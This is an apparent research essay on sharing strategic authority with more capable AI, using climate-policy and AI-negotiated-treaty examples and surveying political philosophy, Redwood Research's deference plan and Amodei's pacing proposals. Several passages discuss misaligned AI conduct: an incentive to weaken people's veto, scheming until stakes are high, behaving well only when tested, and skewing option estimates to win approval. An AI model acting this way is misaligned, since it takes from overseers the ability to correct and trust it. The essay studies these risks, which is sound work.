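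The argument for involving people is stronger when they have no settled opinion. Many have never considered, for example, how much economic growth they would give up to protect people living in 2125, and may form a view only by arguing about it. An AI system that influenced the argument could create the preferences it then satisfied. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) therefore recommends using AI-assisted summaries of public opinion to help people discover what they think, and warns against making the results binding.

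People also need a way to tell whether the system is serving them well. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that this requires a measure of success, and that a far more capable system may be the only one able to judge whether the measure captures what people care about. For instance, a government might track national income and temperature, but both could look healthy while coastal towns fell apart. The system could detect this, but the towns' residents would know it too, which is a reason to keep listening to them.

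### A safeguard against slightly different aims

Even a trustworthy AI system might have aims slightly different from people's. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a test of four language models on dilemmas in which saving five people means causing one death. When intervening only meant pulling a lever, all four models intervened more often than human participants. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge, or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise have survived, Claude was very hesitant and the other three were quite willing. A country's climate strategy could therefore depend on which company supplied its AI system.

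*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a more general danger. People's power to override an AI system reduces how much of its goal the system can expect to achieve, whatever that goal is, other things being equal. The system therefore has an incentive to weaken that power whenever it would gain more than it would lose by doing so, even if its goal is benevolent.

Human review protects against these dangers only if people can detect them. Suppose a system gives slightly less weight to people in 2125 than the public does. Its strategy would look sensible, and ministers would probably miss the bias. Suppose also that their review reduces the strategy's benefits by 1%, and that there is a 2% chance that the system's aims differ enough from the public's to eliminate those benefits entirely. The review would then be worthwhile only if ministers would catch the problem more than half the time.

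### Does being right make anyone the boss?

Even if an AI system had the right aims, it might have no right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the philosopher David Estlund asks: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being correct were enough, whether Catholics had a right to rule would depend only on whether their beliefs were correct. He holds that political authority needs a justification acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken.

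In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund applies this test to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund accepts that a better-educated population would tend to rule more wisely. But people could reasonably suspect that the educated group has biases that cancel out the benefit. They could suspect the same of an AI system, whose training might have left it with biases nobody has identified.

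Critics think this standard is too demanding. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would defeat the case for democracy too. Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* that Jason Brennan considers rule by the well-informed less unjust than letting everyone vote. By similar reasoning, ministers act unjustly toward the people affected when they overrule an adviser whose judgment is better than theirs.

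Anyone who wants experts to rule still has to explain how people would choose which experts to follow. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if following the expert is easier than judging the reasons yourself. If three AI systems recommended three different climate strategies, citizens would have to work out which to believe, and their existing values would probably influence the choice.

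In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) objects to blind political deference. She calls deference blind only if you have no reason to expect the decisions to match those you would make with good information. Someone who knows nothing about power grids can therefore defer without doing so blindly, provided they have reason to think the decision-maker shares their values. Someone who defers only because the decision-maker is likely to be correct is deferring blindly, because a correct decision might conflict with their values. Lafont's objection also applies when people freely agree to defer blindly, since people who authorise a dictator would not be living in a democracy, even if they could later change their minds.

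Lafont's objection would therefore not apply to citizens who had good evidence that an AI system shared their aims. But citizens' aims conflict, so no system can share them all. She also holds that those in power owe each person they coerce a justification that takes that person's views seriously, however mistaken the views seem. An AI system might write such justifications more patiently than any minister, but it would also have to be open to revising its conclusions.

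In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher worries about governments organised around algorithms that limit people's ability to take part in decisions and understand them. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to any free space. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. He argues that when a government uses a system to coerce people, they must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions, not just know its general purpose. He concedes that resisting such systems would mean losing benefits such as better detection of tax evasion.

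*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. However, a government that uses an algorithm still has duties. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the related question of whether experts or the public should decide which values AI systems follow. They consider two objections to expert control, that it would illegitimately coerce people and that it would give experts illegitimate authority, and find the first more promising. But that objection works only if an AI system's values can coerce its users, as they clearly can when a government enforces the system's climate strategy with taxes and bans.

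Rost distinguishes opaque systems, which better research might make understandable, from incomprehensible ones, whose reasoning people couldn't follow even if they saw every step. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but a system might owe its advantage to reasoning that no person can perform. Forcing it to reason as people do would then remove the advantage.

Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that anyone with unchecked power to interfere in people's lives dominates them, even without using it. On this view, a perfectly kind AI ruler would still dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

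### Governing oneself for its own sake

People may also value making their own decisions regardless of the results. Cosmos Institute argues that struggling with choices and learning from mistakes are part of a good life, and that choice gets some of its meaning from the freedom to choose badly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* adds that deferring to a superintelligence would undermine self-respect, which depends partly on seeing yourself as someone whose claims count.

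An experiment described by Engel casts some doubt on whether people want influence for its own sake. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with one of three voting systems. They paid more for systems that gave them more influence, and they also evaded less tax. But most expected, correctly, that other people would also choose recipients they found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to direct the money where they wanted.

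Choosing where a small tax goes is a poor test of how much people value governing their country. Self-government could also be worth having even if people wouldn't pay much for it in a laboratory. A more serious objection is that climate policy affects people who have no say in it. A bad career choice mostly harms the person who makes it, but a country's weak climate strategy also harms foreigners and people not yet born.

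Still, the case for stepping aside assumes that AI decides better by people's own standards, and those standards may include governing themselves. If they do, a system that decides better by those standards has to count the loss of self-government, and might sometimes leave people to make an otherwise worse decision.

The four reasons for keeping people involved would not all survive equally well as AI improves.

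| Reason to keep people involved | If AI becomes more capable | If people can also verify its aims |
|---|---|---|
| They are evidence of what they value | Weaker as predictions improve, except where people haven't made up their minds | Little change |
| They guard against different aims | More important, but harder for them to do | Much weaker |
| Authority needs reasons they can accept | Stronger if the reasons become harder to follow | Blind deference becomes less of a worry, but incomprehensibility and domination remain |
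| Self-government has worth in itself | Still valid, but costs more as the gap in quality grows | No change |

### Can people choose the ends and leave the means to AI?

An obvious compromise is for people to set the goals and AI to work out how to achieve them. Suppose a government tells an AI system to keep the economy growing while protecting future people from serious climate damage. The system finds a programme that would cost £100 billion now and prevent £1,000 billion of damage in 100 years.

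Whether this is a good deal depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less. Economists often calculate it as

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the expected growth in income per person, δ is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, and η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. A pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The table assumes g is 1.5% a year.

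| δ | η | Discount rate | Value today of preventing the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.6% | £204 billion |
| 1.5% | 1 | 3.0% | £52 billion |
| 0.1% | 2 | 3.1% | £47 billion |
| 1.5% | 2 | 4.5% | £12 billion |

The programme is worth its cost only in the first row. Everyone in this example accepts the same forecasts, so they disagree only about values. Economists have disagreed about δ in practice. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set it at 0.1%, while William Nordhaus used 1.5%. The government's instruction in the example mentioned neither δ nor η, so a system that treated them as technical settings would be deciding how much future people matter.

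The government couldn't avoid this by choosing both numbers in advance. A minister who cares about inequality might set η at 2 to give more weight to the poor, then discover that this also means spending less on future people, who will be richer if the growth forecast is right. The minister might then reconsider η, δ or the whole programme. Lawmakers can't fully decide how to balance their aims in situations they haven't yet imagined. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this problem "relative indeterminacy of aim", in a passage cited in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares AI models to judges.

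The means of reaching a goal can also matter morally. The cheapest way to limit warming might be to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise quickly, so future generations might have to continue it. A government that asked only for a temperature limit may not have intended to leave them that burden.

A defender of the compromise can answer that people needn't set every goal at the start. The system could work on the means until it reached a choice that depended on values, then ask. In this example, it could ask ministers whether a pound should count for half or a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, and show them what each answer would mean for the programme. Ministers would see the choice more clearly than they do in most cabinet papers. This approach would also fit the view in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*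 that people can keep effective control without approving every action.

This is a good answer when a strategy depends on a few value judgements that are easy to see. But a climate model contains thousands of settings, and the system would have to recognise which ones involve values. If it overlooked or hid one, nobody would ask ministers about it. A separate team could examine a random sample, which would probably reveal a common problem but could easily miss a single crucial one.

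### A good proposal that nobody can follow

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a case that this compromise doesn't resolve. An AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can insist on understanding it first. If they always insist, they permanently give up many things AI could do for them.

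Approving the accelerator might be reasonable, because a failure would mostly waste money and would soon be obvious. A climate strategy could fail slowly and do permanent damage. If failure would do 19 times as much harm as success would do good, the government should approve the strategy only when its chance of success is above 95%. The system would need 59 successes in a row on comparable strategies to show a chance that high by the usual statistical standards, and no government will ever have that many to look at.

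One argument for approval comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. People can judge this by results, without understanding how the authority thinks. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but notes that a powerful system could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

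On Danaher's view, the government should refuse, because citizens could not examine the reasons for a policy that binds them. Lafont's test for blind deference would allow approval if citizens had good grounds to think the system shared their values. But she also argues that people can't make a decision their own just by knowing it is probably correct, because they need to see how it fits with their other beliefs.

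Refusing the strategy also harms people. If it would have prevented 10,000 deaths from extreme heat, those deaths will happen, and nobody will be able to prove that the refusal caused them.

The government could also ask for the best strategy that people can understand. If the incomprehensible strategy would prevent 90% of the damage and the understandable one 80%, many people might accept the loss to know what they were agreeing to. If the understandable one would prevent only 20%, insisting on it would be much harder to defend. But both estimates would come from the AI system, and a system trying to get its first choice approved could make the alternative look worse than it was.

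## How could authority over strategy be shared with more capable AI?

People can prepare for a proposal that nobody fully understands by settling in advance which decisions belong to them and which belong to an AI system. A hypothetical treaty shows how five ways of dividing these decisions would work.

Two rival states each tell an AI system to negotiate limits on military AI. After six days, the two systems produce a 900-page treaty that would last 30 years. The main commitments fill 60 pages and cover how much computing power each state may use and how either can withdraw. Another 140 pages deal with inspections and disputes, and the remaining 700 are technical schedules. In one state, a committee of nine people has 72 hours to approve the treaty. On the fourth day, the other state will switch on a huge data centre and then demand better terms.

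A committee member who reads 30 pages an hour for ten hours a day would finish the last page just as the deadline arrived.

### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. People who stop to work out what they want can lose ground to people who spend that time making money, campaigning or arming themselves. Everyone could agree to pause competing, but that would mean halting wars and any economic development that might give somebody an advantage.

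Christiano's alternative is to let AI systems compete on their owners' behalf by earning money, defending them and preserving their share of influence. By then, people would contribute so little to the competition that they could deliberate instead, and later tell the AI systems how to use what the systems had gained.

Under this plan, people decide what they ultimately want and how to settle their disagreements. Christiano pictured this taking ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though he later said that much time might not be realistic. His best guess was that AI systems would first make quick agreements to keep people who deliberate slowly from falling far behind. The AI systems would have to compete well enough to shield people from the effects of competition, and be willing to use their influence as people eventually asked.

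Persuasion is hard to separate in this way. Two states need to talk to learn from each other and compromise, but the same talks let each mislead the other. Each then has a reason to upgrade its AI advisers quickly to win the argument. Christiano suggested that the two sides could deliberate apart for a long time, or agree early not to manipulate each other. He did not expect either approach to solve the problem completely.

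Some groups may also deliberate badly. Competition currently limits the damage, because groups with foolish ideas tend to lose influence. One critic argued that people may reason as well as they do only because of this pressure, since societies adopted better ways of thinking partly to avoid being conquered by those that already had them. Without it, beliefs could drift like fashions, because people hold some of them to show loyalty. The critic thought bad deliberation could easily waste more than half of the future's potential value.

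Christiano agreed that removing this check was "scary" but guessed that the loss would be much smaller. He estimated a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder mistakes. Competition might halve the first loss but would not prevent most of the harder mistakes. He saw little evidence that societies decline permanently in this way. He worried more that people would use AI to lock in a bad view before they could change their minds, and favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment. States could also keep competing in safe ways, such as trying to be the best place to live. Nobody has the data to settle whether 20% or 50% is closer to the truth, but both guesses are large enough to make a permanent commitment risky.

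The committee could apply this by asking the negotiators for a one-year treaty that kept the country safe and left the larger questions open, instead of settling the next 30 years in 72 hours. But the new data centre could make the other state much stronger during that year. As Christiano noticed, two sides might gladly promise to treat each other fairly while neither knows who will come out ahead, but they lose that chance once they find out. The one-year treaty should therefore also set the rules for negotiating the long one.

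### Deferring to AI that is only just capable enough

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a much larger transfer of authority. AI systems would do almost all the work of building safer successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. This would be both a trust handoff and a decision handoff. People would keep the decisions that depend most on long-run values, such as how Earth should be governed, and the power to modify the AI systems or shut them down.

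Redwood Research would defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires and no smarter than top human experts. More capable systems would be harder to oversee, better at seizing power, and more likely to scheme (hide their real aims from the people testing them).

Waiting for a faster system would save little time. Suppose people need 90 days to prepare for the handoff, and the AI then does work that would take human experts a year. A system 20 times as fast as the experts would finish in 18 days, and one 500 times as fast in less than a day. The total would fall only from 108 days to 91, because people would still need 90 days to prepare.

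The conditions are hardest to meet for work that nobody can check, including most strategy. The AI must reason well with little or no feedback, foresee safety problems and make strategic choices about as well as the best human experts. It must not be scheming, and it must also try as hard to serve people's interests on a vague, open-ended task as on one where they could catch it cutting corners. Its competence and motivation must last through the equivalent of decades of work by thousands of copies, and it must keep accepting correction during that time.

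People would have to test for these qualities on smaller tasks and hope the results carried over. The tests would be worthless if the AI behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, and Redwood Research mostly assumes someone has already solved that problem. It also hopes a good enough first system would make each successor wiser and better aligned than the last, but it admits nobody knows quite how this would work or how hard it would be.

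Redwood Research expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if people have only a few months, and much easier with a few years. It guesses that if the handoff started well, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over other threats. It treats a rushed handoff as a last resort that carries huge risks.

Experts on AI safety disagree sharply, which suggests that good judgement in this field is hard to recognise, let alone build. Redwood Research replies that thoughtful experts who disagree would probably all do well enough. Poor judgement within that range might slow the work fivefold without ruining it. Plentiful AI labour could also try several approaches at once, and human researchers would face the same disagreements. This reply is more convincing for research than for treaties, because a laboratory that picks the wrong method can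 try another, while a state that gives up its right to inspect may not get it back.

If the state had fully deferred, the committee would have made its main decision months earlier, when it chose to trust its negotiator. In 72 hours, the committee could confirm that the treaty leaves long-run values to people and that the state can still correct its own AI, but it could not gather missing evidence about the negotiator's judgement. The committee could instead defer in part, leaving 840 pages to the AI and deciding the 60 pages of main commitments itself. Redwood Research accepts partial deference as an interim stage, until people become too slow to be useful.

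### Reserving some decisions for people

A state could instead reserve certain decisions for people, however capable AI becomes. These might include going to war, changing the constitution and making any commitment that lasts longer than a generation.

Moon and Boudreaux make a similar proposal that is easier to measure: policymakers should consider setting a minimum number of people in every decisive coalition in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how much legitimacy the decision needs and how easily people could reverse it. They suggest that bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of these coalitions as a measure of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

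Suppose AI systems hold three of the committee's nine seats. If the treaty needs five votes to pass, two people and the three AI systems can approve it against the wishes of the other four people. Requiring seven votes would guarantee that at least four of the six people agreed, but it would also let the AI systems block a treaty that all six people wanted. The committee can avoid both problems by counting the people's votes separately and requiring four out of six, whatever the AI systems prefer.

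None of this protects people from agenda control. Even if people held all nine seats, as they do in the treaty case, the committee would still be choosing between a text that AI systems wrote and no treaty at all. A committee could copy a habit that Boudreaux describes in an interview published by RAND. He sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, and he treats it as a warning sign when the model's suggestion is easy to accept.

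The committee would have to do this before the negotiation starts. It could write down the terms it wants, the terms it would refuse and the subjects it reserves for itself. When the treaty arrived, members could read the 60 pages of main commitments in two hours and spend the remaining 28 hours arguing about them and consulting outsiders.

The committee might still miss an important commitment in a technical schedule. The treaty could guard against this by stating that anything affecting a reserved subject has no legal force unless it appears in the 60 pages. Overlooking a clause on page 612 would then do much less harm, though lawyers would argue about which clauses affect a reserved subject.

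This arrangement requires less of the AI than deferring to it would. The negotiator's values do not have to match the public's on every question, but either it must describe the options honestly or the committee must have another source good enough to expose a misleading description.

### Buying more time

The first three proposals do not change the deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

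*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law. One is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, which would give people evidence for deciding whether the model was safe enough to help build the next one. The model would not need to be trustworthy when the wait began, but testers would need to be able to find any danger before it ended.

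Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and may lengthen it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

Two sets of forecasts suggest that these measures would cause modest delays. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

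| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
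| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Delaying a training run has even less effect because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect, though. The two sets of forecasts don't confirm each other, because they share that model and any error in it would affect both. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the 60 to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

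Amodei had hoped slowing down could gain an extra year or two, but 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He considers even six weeks a substantial sacrifice, and points out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

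The small estimates are a good argument for a longer waiting period, but not for having no waiting period. Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step and sees the 14-day trial as useful practice. A regulator could also lengthen the wait in an existing rule more quickly than a legislature could pass a new rule.

The estimated delay of 126 days is short for AI safety research but 42 times as long as the committee's 72 hours. Amodei's rule covers the use of AI to build AI, so the two states would need their own version for treaties. They might agree, for example, that no treaty written by AI can take effect until 60 days after its publication. Each member would then have 600 working hours instead of 30. The committee could ask the negotiators which options they had rejected, commission a rival draft and consult the public.

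For this plan to work, the other state would have to leave the data centre switched off for the 60 days, which inspectors could verify by measuring its electricity use. If the other state refused, the committee would have to choose between approving a treaty it had barely read and risking worse terms later.

### Matching authority to the type of decision

An organisation could also give AI more authority over some types of decision than others, and extend that authority in steps as the AI proves itself. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) presents a mathematical model of dividing authority by decision type, and the model casts doubt on extending authority in steps.

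The model builds on work by the economist Eric Van den Steen, who defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. A strategist, human or AI, either controls a decision or only advises the manager responsible for it. Let s be the chance that the strategist is right, m the chance that the manager is right, and f the chance that the manager follows the strategist's advice. With control, the decision is right with probability s. With advice alone, it is right with probability

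f·s + (1 − f)·m

Giving the strategist control therefore raises the chance of a right decision by (1 − f)(s − m). The gain is large when the strategist is much better than the manager and the manager seldom listens. The table applies this formula to two of Gans's invented examples.

| Decision | AI is right | Manager is right | Manager follows AI | Right with advice only | Right with AI control |
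|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising a supply chain | 90% | 80% | 85% | 88.5% | 90% |
| Entering a new market | 70% | 60% | 40% | 64% | 70% |

The AI is better at supply chains, but giving it control there adds only 1.5 percentage points because managers already follow its advice. Giving it control in the new market, where it is less accurate and managers trust it less, adds six percentage points.

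Gans concludes that authority should depend on how much data is available for a decision. People should lead when there is little data and much depends on judgement. When there is plenty of data, people can keep formal control because AI can persuade them by showing its analysis. Gans recommends giving AI formal control, with people overseeing it, only when the amount of data is in between. The AI's authority should then shrink as people come to trust it, which is the opposite of extending it in steps.

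The full model also counts the benefit of making decisions fit together. A strategist who knows less than the manager about shop design could still help a retail chain by matching its shops to its customers. Gans's figures for the value of AI control are much higher than those above, at 0.22 for the supply chain and 0.46 for the new market, mainly because they leave out the cases in which a manager ignores the advice and is right anyway. When a manager follows the advice, Gans also calculates its value from the manager's confidence instead of the strategist's. For a human strategist entering the new market, the paper mistakenly prints 0.16 where its calculation gives 0.32.

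Two of the model's assumptions matter more than its arithmetic. The first is that AI is analytical and people are intuitive, a contrast that Gans admits draws on stereotypes. The second is that a strategist's confidence equals its chance of being right, so an AI that was confidently wrong would look like an ideal candidate for control. The managers' reluctance to follow it might be the only sign of trouble, and giving the AI control would override that reluctance.

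The shrinking authority is also less reassuring than it sounds. If managers followed the AI's advice every time, their formal control would add nothing. The organisation would already have handed its decisions to the AI, even though every manager kept their title.

For the treaty, the state could let AI settle the 700 pages of technical schedules while officials check a sample. The committee would approve the 140 pages on inspections clause by clause and decide the main commitments itself. Reading these two parts, 200 pages in all, would take six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves more than 23 hours for discussion. To extend the AI's authority in steps, the state might let it settle the inspection rules too once ten smaller agreements had worked well for two years.

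A good record on small decisions may be weak evidence of how an AI will handle large ones. An honest AI could be excellent at technical schedules and poor at judging what might start a war, while a scheming one would have strong reason to behave well until the stakes were high enough. The state can limit this danger by combining the steps with a list of decisions reserved for people, so that the AI's authority never extends to decisions people couldn't reverse.

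### The five proposals compared

The committee could combine several of these proposals. A 60-day standstill would give it time, and it could use a reserved list to decide where to use that time. Full deference is the hardest to combine with the rest because it removes people from the strategic choices that the other proposals are meant to protect.

| Proposal | What people decide | Time they need | What must be true of the AI | Main objection | What the committee does with the treaty |
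|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deliberation from competition | What they ultimately want | Ten years or more | Protects their position and later follows their wishes | Persuasion gets through, and some groups deliberate badly | Asks for a one-year treaty with rules for negotiating the next |
| Defer to AI that is just capable enough | When to defer, and long-run values | Months to prepare, preferably years | Matches top experts, isn't scheming and tries hard on work nobody can check | Experts disagree about what good judgement is | Checks that people can still correct the AI, then approves |
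| Reserve decisions and set a minimum number of people | Everything on the reserved list | Hours for the treaty's main commitments, plus preparation | Describes the options honestly, or another source can expose it | AI may still choose the options | Sets its terms beforehand and decides the 60 pages itself |
| Buy time | Whether a new model is safe enough to help build the next | 60 to 90 days at first | Any danger is detectable during the wait | The delay is short, and rivals may not wait | Seeks a 60-day standstill before the treaty takes effect |
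| Match authority to the decision and extend it in steps | Matters of judgement, and when to extend the AI's authority | Hours for each treaty, years for each step | Has a record that predicts how it will do on harder decisions | Small decisions may not predict large ones | Leaves the schedules to AI and decides the rest |
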